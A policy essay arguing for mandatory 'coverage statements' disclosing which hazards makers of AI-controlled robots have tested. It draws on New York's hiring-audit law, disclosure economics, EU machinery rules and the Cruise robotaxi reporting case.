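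Suppose two employers use the same program to score CVs. One makes the score its most important criterion, so the law requires it to publish an audit. The other gives the score and an interview equal weight, so the law doesn't apply. Applicants see the same web form at both companies and can't find out how the score is used. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

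An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing audit. A robot maker could fail to file a coverage statement for much the same reasons.

| Why an employer might appear silent | Is it breaking the law? | The equivalent for a robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No | The robot has no learned model |
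| It has never heard of the law | Yes | The same |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong | It has decided that the model isn't safety related |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is using the tool | It is waiting for a laboratory |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | It has test records but keeps them private |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not by doing so | It gives the statement only to buyers |
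| It posted the documents where few people will look | Possibly | It put the statement deep in a manual |

The third explanation seems to be common. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. But robot makers could make the same claim to avoid disclosure if a rule depended on how they described a model's role, as some duties under EU machinery law already do.

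Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover tools based on their purpose. Any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer claimed to give the results. A rule for robots could similarly cover any machine in which a learned model chooses movements near people. A buyer, union official or rival could then often tell, without inside information, whether the maker should have filed a disclosure.

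### What the posted audits contained

The first published audits looked very good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the 2023 sample had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. This does not prove that employers hid bad results, but selective posting would produce this pattern.

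For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so many audits can contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

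Some of the audits bore little relation to how employers used the tools. The law lets an employer post an audit based on pooled data from other employers that use the same software, so the audit may include little or no data from the employer's own hiring. A robot maker could do something similar by citing the model developer's tests on a different robot arm. If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't test how the tool scored applicants.

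Missing data could also change the results. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else. The researchers could do this calculation because the law requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out. That requirement is the part of the law most like a coverage statement.

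Vendors sometimes ignored such gaps when they described the results. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group or mention missing data. A maker's sales staff could do the same with a coverage statement by quoting "13 of 24 cells tested" and leaving out why the other 11 were not tested.

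Employers also did not always keep the record up to date. An employer that keeps using a tool must have a new audit each year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address, which erased the old one. The researchers recommend that employers send every audit, with the tool's version number, to a central public archive in a standard machine-readable format.

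### What the city's inspectors missed

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law largely in response to complaints. But it is difficult for applicants to suspect a violation when they cannot see whether an employer is using a tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

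In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

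The department had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A robot regulator could easily miss problems in coverage statements too, because checking that a form is complete is much easier than judging whether "not applicable" is true.

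That review also looked at employers that had posted something. An employer that posted nothing gave the department no document to examine, so it ran less risk of criticism than one that tried to comply and made mistakes. A regulator could reduce this problem by starting its inspections from a list of robots in use instead of from disclosure forms.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of hiring tools. It has since gained money, staff and a commissioner with a reputation for tough enforcement, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients in November. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The law may therefore achieve more under a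 more active regulator than its early record suggests, but a bigger budget does not change who decides whether a tool is covered.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that a disclosure rule works through a cycle. People notice the information, understand it and make different choices, and the organisations that disclosed it notice those choices and improve. The cycle is most likely to work when the information fits into decisions that both sides already make. If any step fails, the rule produces documents but little improvement.

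In a standard example, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants in 1998 to display a hygiene grade near the entrance, so a poor grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures with better data and found that they did not support the reported effect of the grades. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, and illness then fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that restaurants raised their scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer people became ill.

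*More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is much more pessimistic. It argues that mandated disclosure usually fails when it is meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated decisions. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must provide it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well, and each of these steps often fails. People also receive too many disclosures to read them all, and lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems cheap and is easy to agree on.

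The New York evidence supports them. The students were trained and knew which documents to look for, but often failed to find them after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a website. Wright and colleagues thought none of the audits contained enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply. They also cite research showing that disclosure can backfire. In one experiment, statements that an employer welcomed applicants of all backgrounds reduced applications from minority job seekers.

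This is a strong argument against handing a warehouse worker or a family the full grid of hazards and layers. It applies much less to an integrator's safety engineer, who has to choose a robot, assess its risks and decide where to put the barriers. Similarly, few patients read the results tables on ClinicalTrials.gov, but researchers who combine trials and write treatment guidelines need them. Earlier studies cited by DeVito and colleagues found that these tables were often more complete than journal articles. A coverage statement is likely to be useful if it reaches specialists like these while they are making a decision.

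NHTSA notes that some states may consider a company's self-assessment when they decide whether to let it test on their roads. A company has a good reason to write a clear self-assessment if officials will refuse a permit without one, but less reason if they only "may consider" it.

For a disclosure rule to work, firms must also expect to lose less by disclosing than by keeping quiet. An employer that posts a poor bias audit may give a federal regulator or an applicant's lawyer evidence against it. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fines at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, though the federal settlement they cite was for only $365,000. But the city had not been fining anyone, so keeping quiet was probably still cheaper.

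Robot makers would face similar pressure. If a robot crushed a worker's hand, a lawyer would look for the entry that read "crushing: not tested". Under Local Law 144, an employer can avoid creating bad evidence by never doing an audit. A coverage statement removes some of that advantage because the maker must admit it did no test. But it also gives the maker a new reason to omit the hazard or mark it "not applicable", which is another reason to take the list of hazards from a technical standard.

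Mandatory disclosures can still be false. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution studies that found false readings from both companies and their outside auditors. In a coverage statement, the number of trials would be the easiest thing to falsify, because a buyer cannot tell from a form whether the maker dropped 60 boxes or six.

The best evidence that a disclosure rule changed what firms did is the timing of trial results. Sponsors had a year to report, and they submitted few results early on but many more as the deadline approached. This pattern was clearest among commercial sponsors, and it appeared even though the FDA was not issuing fines. Among trials that missed the deadline, however, those with commercial sponsors were more likely to stay unreported. The deadline seems to have prompted sponsors that were prepared to comply, but to have had little effect on the rest.

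A disclosure rule can also make a firm reconsider the product. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure and discuss their tools. A robot maker filling in the grid might likewise notice that it had never tested the arm with a person under the shelf, and run that test before anyone else asked. This is plausible, but the New York evidence for it is one reply out of 26, and that employer's decision did not help applicants elsewhere.

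## How would it be enforced?

Enforcement would rely mostly on records. A regulator could find a missing coverage statement by comparing the filings with the robots on sale, and could expose a false one by asking for the logs of the tests it lists. It would be much harder to discover that a maker had run a test, disliked the result and left it out. EU law lets authorities take a machine off the market over incomplete paperwork, but few testers, if any, know both robots and AI well enough to check the contents.

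### Three ways to break the rule

A firm could file nothing, file something false, or file something true that misleads the reader.

| Violation | Example | How a regulator could detect it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | An integrator sells the warehouse robot without filing | Look up the serial numbers of robots found at workplaces | The rule covers the robot, and no filing exists |
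| False statement | The maker enters 60 real trials but ran six | Ask for logs and video, and interview the test staff | Records of only six trials |
| True but misleading statement | The maker enters 60 real trials, all with an empty box | Have an engineer read the test procedures | The missing fact, and a reason it would matter to a buyer |

Proving that a firm filed nothing is easy if outsiders can tell which robots the rule covers. In New York, they could not tell which hiring tools were covered. Proving that a number in a filing is false is also fairly easy, but proving that a maker was wrong to write "not applicable" is harder, because that is a judgement.

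On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, after certifying that they met every applicable federal standard. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind that certification. The inquiry will consider how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply. A robot regulator could audit "not applicable" entries in the same way, without waiting for an accident.

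The law must specify whether a misleading statement is a violation only if the firm meant to mislead. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) is stricter, holding that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, whatever it intended. A coverage rule could combine the two approaches by making firms correct any misleading entry, fining them for carelessness and reserving criminal charges for deliberate lies.

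Even a proven case may bring only a light penalty. A judge found that Tesla had misled customers in advertising its driver-assistance features and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

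### Checking the entries

The cheapest way to enforce disclosure is to bar robots from sale until their makers file. A maker would upload its statement, software would check that every hazard on a standard list had an entry, and the maker would receive a filing number. Importers and distributors could not sell the robot without that number. The software would catch missing entries, but it would not check whether the entries were true.

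The European Union's Machinery Regulation would already supply much of this power if the statement became a required part of the technical documentation. Under Article 46, a national authority that finds the documentation missing or incomplete must order the firm to fix it. If the firm does not, the authority can restrict or ban sales, or have the machine withdrawn or recalled. However, the article lists false information as a fault only for details such as the maker's name and address, so it covers a complete but untrue statement less clearly.

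A notified body could compare the statement with the maker's risk assessment before sale. It must refuse a certificate if the machine fails the safety requirements, and it can later suspend or withdraw its approval of a maker's quality system. But most VLA-controlled robots will probably not need a notified body, so someone else would have to check their statements.

Test logs are the best evidence of coverage. Sixty real handovers should leave 60 time-stamped records, each with the arm's position, the software version and usually a video. An inspector can count the records, check that the software version matches the one on the form and see how many different boxes the testers used. The EU's general market-surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, lets authorities demand technical data, inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart.

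An inspector could check a sample of the logs instead of reading them all. The invented warehouse maker marked 13 cells "tested". If three of those entries were false and the inspector checked four at random, she would have a 71 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one were false, her chance would fall to 31 per cent. She should therefore always check the one physical cell, where a false entry could do the most harm, and pick the others at random.

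Re-testing a robot measures its performance but cannot confirm that the maker ran the trials it reported. If an independent tester repeated the 60 handovers and the robot dropped nothing, the maker might still have invented its trials, because a good robot passes whether or not anyone tested it before. A single drop would not prove that the maker lied either, since a robot that drops one box in 100 has a 45 per cent chance of dropping at least one in 60 handovers. If the robot dropped six, however, its true rate would probably be near 10 per cent, and a robot with that rate would complete 60 handovers without a drop only about once in 550 attempts. The regulator would then have good reason to ask how the maker recorded no drops.

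Inspectors can also use accidents to decide which cell to check. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that tests before release cannot reveal every problem and that governments need reports of failures in use. If a robot crushed somebody's hand, an inspector could start with the logs for crushing.

None of this would reliably uncover a test that the maker ran and concealed. Regulators depend on employees to report such tests, and the lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety suggests that employees take a risk by speaking. The EU's whistleblower directive covers product safety. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for treating her that way. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, so it would not help an engineer who wanted to report hidden drop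 tests.

Under American vehicle law, NHTSA can also pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in a large case. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. A similar reward would attract few robot engineers if the fines were small.

### Fines, recalls and lawsuits

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | National authorities | Each country sets its own |
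| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | National authorities | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; €7.5 million or 1 per cent for misleading an authority |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US crash-reporting order | NHTSA | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series |

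The AI Act's penalty for misleading an authority would best suit a false coverage statement, but the Act's high-risk rules will not apply directly to industrial robots. Under the Machinery Regulation, penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and can be criminal for serious breaches. Member states had until 20 October 2026 to tell the Commission which penalties they had chosen. Nobody has enforced the Regulation yet, because it applies only from January 2027.

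The two state laws concern catastrophic risks, so a lie about dropped boxes would not normally violate either. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet, and New York's law is not yet in force.

A firm can always comply easily by writing "not tested", so it gains from a false entry only if a fuller form wins customers. If a false entry brought in $200,000 of profit and the regulator caught one in 20, the fine would have to exceed $4 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Neither state law allows a fine that large for a single violation.

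A recall could cost much more. Under Article 43 of the Machinery Regulation, an authority with sufficient reason to think a robot is dangerous evaluates it and orders the firm to correct any breach by a deadline. If the firm misses the deadline, the authority must restrict or ban sales, or have the robot withdrawn or recalled. It must also inform the public. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Article 45 lets an authority act against a robot that meets the safety requirements but still endangers people, so the authority would not have to prove that the coverage statement was false.

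Injured people may also sue. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. An entry of "tested, 60" without logs to support it would then expose the maker to serious legal risk. A buyer who relied on that entry might also have a claim for misrepresentation.

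### The Cruise case

The fullest example of enforcement against a maker of embodied AI involves Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

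NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the crash-reporting rule then in force, gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day. The form required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Notes on the firm's report by the programmer Dan Luu give the sequence. At 3.45 a.m., an employee told colleagues that the car had driven on after the collision. By 6.28, the full video was in their chat channel. Cruise tried to show it to NHTSA at 10.30, but the picture froze at key moments and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the video at 1.40 p.m. and, an hour later, filed a written report that left out the dragging.

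The ten-day report left it out too. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal filed the report after checking for updates, and nobody had told the paralegal to add those facts.

Agencies learned of the dragging at different times. City officials saw the full video without technical trouble on the afternoon of 3 October and asked about the dragging. Forbes reported the dragging three days later. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, however, concluded that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, in its briefings. NHTSA says it discovered that Cruise had omitted the dragging when it watched the video it had requested. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November.

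| Date | Authority | Action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | No fine |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalised Cruise for withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Penalised incomplete crash reports and required two years of extra reporting | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Charged Cruise over a false report, then deferred prosecution for three years | $500,000 |

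The fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The utilities commission's penalty was the smallest. Cruise first offered $75,000. The commission's judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise's president immediately agreed, Local News Matters reported. Claims Journal (2024) described the resulting $112,500 penalty as the maximum. In an earlier ruling, the commission had also raised the possibility of penalties of up to $100,000 a day, or $1.5 million in all, under a law that applies only where no other penalty exists. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and relied on the one Cruise had paid for.

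Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was probably close to the most NHTSA could have obtained for the two incomplete reports. The one-day report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. At today's maximum of $27,874 a day for each report, the penalty for those 54 days would be about $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* does not explain how the agency set the amount. Cruise also had to review its old reports, and it amended four others.

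The order required Cruise to send NHTSA its safety measures and thresholds every 90 days, including any result that would make the company scale back its service. NHTSA learned more from this than from the voluntary self-assessments, but it still did not ask for a list of what Cruise had left untested. The arrangement did not last long, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

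The criminal case required proof of intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive in the spoken briefings, but the charge concerned the written report.

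The permit suspension was the fastest sanction. It came 22 days after the crash and immediately stopped the driverless service in California, while the federal penalty took almost a year. A power to halt operations therefore seems more useful than a large fine. However, the DMV also judged the cars unsafe, so it is unclear how the agency would have punished the omission alone.

Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", an approach Quinn Emanuel called fundamentally flawed. A robot maker likewise should not be able to excuse a misleading entry in a coverage statement by pointing out that the truth was somewhere in the attached logs. The paralegal's report suggests a further safeguard, having an engineer who has seen the logs sign the form.

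### Why a missing test is harder to find than a missing crash

A skipped test is harder to detect than a crash because it leaves no injury, witness or footage. An inspector can find it only if the maker has claimed to have run the test, or if a standard list shows that it should have. Even after a crash, Cruise's reports stayed incomplete for a month, although firefighters had freed a woman from under the car, a magazine had published the story and the regulator had a video.

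A false "not tested" may be the hardest lie to catch. Suppose a robot arm crushed a dummy's hand in a private trial and the maker reported that hazard as "not tested". Few people would suspect a firm of understating its own testing, and buyers would see an ordinary gap instead of a known danger. Registering tests in advance would help, as it does for clinical trials. The law could also punish a false "not tested" more severely than a false "tested", since the maker knew of the hazard and hid it.

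Since the Cruise case, NHTSA has relaxed its crash-reporting order in ways that a coverage rule should probably not copy. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the deadline for reporting serious crashes at five days instead of one. According to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its own follow-up often took several days anyway, and the changes helped cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

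NHTSA also dropped the monthly report in which a company confirmed that it had nothing to disclose. The report was tedious, but a company hiding a crash had to file a false statement. Now it can send nothing, just like a company that has had no crashes. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new order does not meaningfully address underreporting. The loss of the monthly report is another reason to make robot makers write "not tested" instead of leaving a cell blank.

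Outsiders may not see the most useful part of a crash report. Companies can ask NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to keep three items confidential. One is the written narrative, where Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Another is whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions. If robot makers could withhold the equivalent entries, buyers, journalists and rivals could not help the regulator find mistakes in them.

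### Who could do the work?

Failure-First would divide enforcement among existing institutions. Government AI safety institutes would write the test methods and accredit independent testers to examine the robots. Workplace safety regulators would inspect sites and punish firms, and a small separate body would handle attack research that could help both defenders and attackers. Failure-First argues that a single new agency would take years to build expertise, would clash with existing regulators and would be easier for industry to capture.

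The division makes sense because, according to Failure-First, each institution lacks what the others have. In March 2026 it found no programme for testing embodied AI at the American, British or Australian institutes. Workplace regulators understood machines but had no way to evaluate AI. However, the plan asks the institutes to accredit laboratories, which is specialist work that national accreditation bodies usually do. The American and British institutes also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 as their governments put more weight on security, so physical hazards such as falling boxes may not be a priority for them.

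Workplace regulators do not normally inspect private homes, so a household humanoid would need a consumer-product regulator. In the United States, the federal workplace agency can penalise a warehouse company for using an unsafe robot, but generally not the firm that built it. Europe's market-surveillance authorities are better suited to enforcing coverage statements because they have powers over manufacturers, importers and distributors.

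There are probably too few suitable testers. Failure-First says that no current institution can test attacks that depend on a robot's physical surroundings, though it sells assessments itself and so has an interest in the claim. Even a competent laboratory would have no agreed test to use, since EUROGIP found no harmonised machinery standards for AI.

The EU has a procedure for approving testers, which it calls notified bodies. A member state proposes a body, usually with an accreditation certificate. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no certificate. The Commission publishes a list of approved bodies and the work each may do, so a robot maker can check whether any of them is authorised to assess learned safety systems. If doubts about a body arise later, the Commission must investigate.

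Makers normally pay the notified body that assesses them, which gives the body a reason to please them. EU law limits this incentive by forbidding notified bodies to tie staff pay to the number or results of assessments. Notified bodies must also tell others doing similar work about negative results, which makes it harder for a rejected maker to seek approval from a more lenient body.

Failure-First proposes stronger separation between testers and industry. Testers' staff could not have worked for the firm under test in the previous three years, and industry could suggest test methods but not control them. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the American aviation regulator delegated some certification work to Boeing's own engineers. But the proposal does not settle who would pay the testers. It defines an independent tester as one that the developer and deployer do not fund, but also recommends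 that testers draw their income from a broad base of clients, and the obvious clients are developers and deployers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) suggests a solution. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported false readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

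Robot makers could pay into a similar fund, and the regulator could choose the tester at random. Random assignment works only if there are several qualified testers, and there may be very few for learned robots at first. Inspectors could start with test logs, because counting time-stamped trials doesn't require a robot laboratory.

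## Should regulators require it?

Regulators have good reason to require coverage statements from makers of robots that work near people, but a rule that let those makers test nothing would be too weak. Without a rule, makers have little incentive to disclose gaps in their testing, because buyers often don't notice when a seller leaves that information out. Most objections to coverage statements apply more strongly to compulsory testing, except the objection that a completed statement could make a robot look safer than it is.

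### Why makers might disclose without a law

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

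Suppose ten makers sell similar robots, and buyers will pay more for better coverage. The first maker has tested 10 per cent of the relevant hazards and layers, the second 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. If none discloses its coverage, buyers assume each has the average, 55 per cent. The five makers above that figure lose money by staying silent, so they publish. Buyers then lower their estimate for the remaining makers, and the best of those publish too. Economists call this process "unravelling".

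| Round | Coverage of the silent makers | Their average | Who now discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 per cent | 55 per cent | The makers with 60 to 100 per cent |
| 2 | 10 to 50 per cent | 30 per cent | The makers with 40 and 50 per cent |
| 3 | 10 to 30 per cent | 20 per cent | The maker with 30 per cent |
| 4 | 10 and 20 per cent | 15 per cent | The maker with 20 per cent |
| 5 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | Nobody |

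Eventually, every maker except the one with the worst coverage discloses, and buyers work out that maker's coverage anyway. If this happened in practice, a disclosure law would add only paperwork.

Grossman's argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of the product. Coverage fits this assumption well because a robot maker knows which tests it ran, even if it doesn't know how safe its robot is.

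Yet of the seven developers compared earlier, only Google DeepMind appears to describe safety tests of its current models. Perlo and colleagues accept that regulation might be unnecessary if safety became a selling point, as privacy did for Apple, but they expect the profits from selling robots quickly to discourage companies from competing on safety.

### Where the argument breaks down

The first problem is that buyers may not notice when a seller leaves information out. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a game in which one player had private information and could either disclose it to another player or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and hid bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately.

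If robot buyers kept assuming that a maker that disclosed nothing had 55 per cent coverage, the unravelling would stop after the first round. Buyers would keep treating the five remaining silent makers as if they had 55 per cent coverage, when their average was 30. A warehouse company that buys robots once every few years gets little feedback that might correct this mistake.

Disclosure also costs money. Suppose publishing costs a maker as much as it would earn from ten more percentage points of coverage. The maker with 30 per cent coverage then gains nothing by leaving a silent group that averages 20 per cent. The three makers with the worst coverage therefore stay silent, although buyers most need to know about them.

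Buyers may also be unable to read everything. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), sellers disclose everything if buyers can detect withholding. But if buyers can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. The invented warehouse maker tested 13 of 24 cells, so if its customers read only four, it could show them four marked "tested". A standard form prevents this because the maker no longer chooses which cells to show, and any gap is visible.

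Silence is harder to interpret because it is sometimes a sign of quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A buyer might therefore mistake a famous robot maker's silence about its evaluation coverage for confidence.

Finally, the people a robot could injure, such as workers and pedestrians, are often not the ones who bought it. Even a very suspicious buyer may therefore pay little extra for tests that mainly protect others.

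### Could a rule make firms test less?

Compulsory disclosure can discourage firms from investigating the risks of their products. In the model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012), firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results to themselves.

For example, a maker might consider a test that costs $50,000. It expects a 70 per cent chance of a good result, which would add $100,000 in profit, and a 30 per cent chance of a bad result, which would cost it $200,000 in lost sales if buyers found out. If the maker is allowed to hide a bad result, it gains $20,000 on average by testing (0.7 × $100,000 − $50,000). If it must publish either result, it loses $40,000 on average (0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 − $50,000). The maker would therefore skip the test, and nobody would learn about any hazard it would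 have revealed.

The risk that disclosure will discourage testing is a serious objection to a rule that makes firms publish results, but a weaker one to a coverage statement. A maker that skips the test has to write "not tested", which counts against it. If it runs the test and gets a bad result, the form shows only that it ran the test. Leaving pass rates off the compulsory form therefore protects the incentive to test, although buyers learn less.

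The effect also depends on who pays for injuries. In a working-paper version of the same study, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that the two kinds of disclosure rule are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. The firm then bears the cost of the risk whether or not buyers know about it.

### Are the methods ready?

A maker could reasonably object that it cannot report its coverage of a layer that nobody has properly defined. The action layer is the weakest. Failure-First tried using a small AI model to grade 80 outputs from attacks on robot models, and the grader classified 56 per cent as safe. Failure-First concluded that models this small were inadequate graders. In March 2026 it estimated that reliable text-layer testing was up to three months away, action-layer testing six to 12 months and physical-layer testing 12 to 36 months.

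The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the American-based standards organisation ASTM International and the Singaporean government agency Enterprise Singapore, reports similar problems. No globally recognised set of tests can confirm that behaviour a robot learned in simulation will carry over to the real world. The white paper adds that accuracy often falls from 95 per cent in the laboratory to 60 per cent in the field, but cites no study for these figures.

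A disclosure form can define each layer by what the tester observed (words, commands or physical contact) and let the maker choose the method. If no method exists, the maker can give that as the reason for the gap. Immature methods are a much better argument against a compulsory pass mark than against mandatory disclosure, because a regulator needs a reliable test before it can fairly ban a robot for failing one.

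The reply is stronger than the objection except at the action layer, where two makers could both enter "tested" after running tests that nobody could compare. Until the industry agrees on a common format for robot commands, the form should require makers to name the method they used.

### Would a fixed form freeze the science?

Failure-First cites a car safety example that seems to support this objection. Early crash tests used a single dummy based on an average man, and cars could pass while being lethal to women, children and elderly people. By Failure-First's account, it took 30 years to add dummies that represented women and children. Robot makers might similarly address only the hazards listed on the form. Perlo and colleagues also warn that large international standards bodies may be too slow to keep up.

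But the problem with crash-test dummies arose because regulators fixed the test. If they had asked carmakers which kinds of people their tests represented, carmakers would have reported from the start that they had not tested for women. A coverage form does need a list of hazards, but that list would change less than test methods, which may change every year. Crushing, burning and falling loads will remain hazards however robots are trained.

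The objection is therefore fairly weak against a law that prescribes a disclosure form, though it is strong against one that prescribes tests. Lawmakers could specify the form's fields in the law, have a committee revise the list of hazards every year or two, and require makers to add any hazard they discover between revisions.

### Would a completed form reassure people falsely?

The hardest objection to answer is that a buyer who sees an official form with a filing number and a long column of "tested" may assume that the government has approved the robot. The form could be accurate in every cell and still omit the main danger. Failure-First compares this to the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which checked whether each bank could survive on its own but did not measure the risk that many would fail together. Similarly, a form that lists hazards one by one could miss an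 accident that involves two of them, such as a robot swerving to avoid a worker and pulling over a shelf.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure usually reply that claims such as "passed safety testing" already give buyers false reassurance, and that a list of gaps is less reassuring than a slogan. Experiments by Jin and colleagues lend this some support, because if people read too little into a seller's silence, replacing it with the words "not tested" should help them. But those experiments concerned sellers who withheld information, whereas a nearly complete form could falsely reassure buyers by disclosing so much.

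Which side is stronger depends on who reads the form. A safety engineer who knows that 60 clean trials are compatible with a 5 per cent failure rate is unlikely to mistake it for a guarantee, but a family buying a household humanoid might well. Regulators could ban logos, total scores and the word "approved", but none of the work discussed here measures how people would interpret the form. A regulator could test this cheaply before making the form compulsory, by showing it to some buyers and an ordinary brochure to others, then asking both groups whether they would let the robot lift a box over somebody's head.

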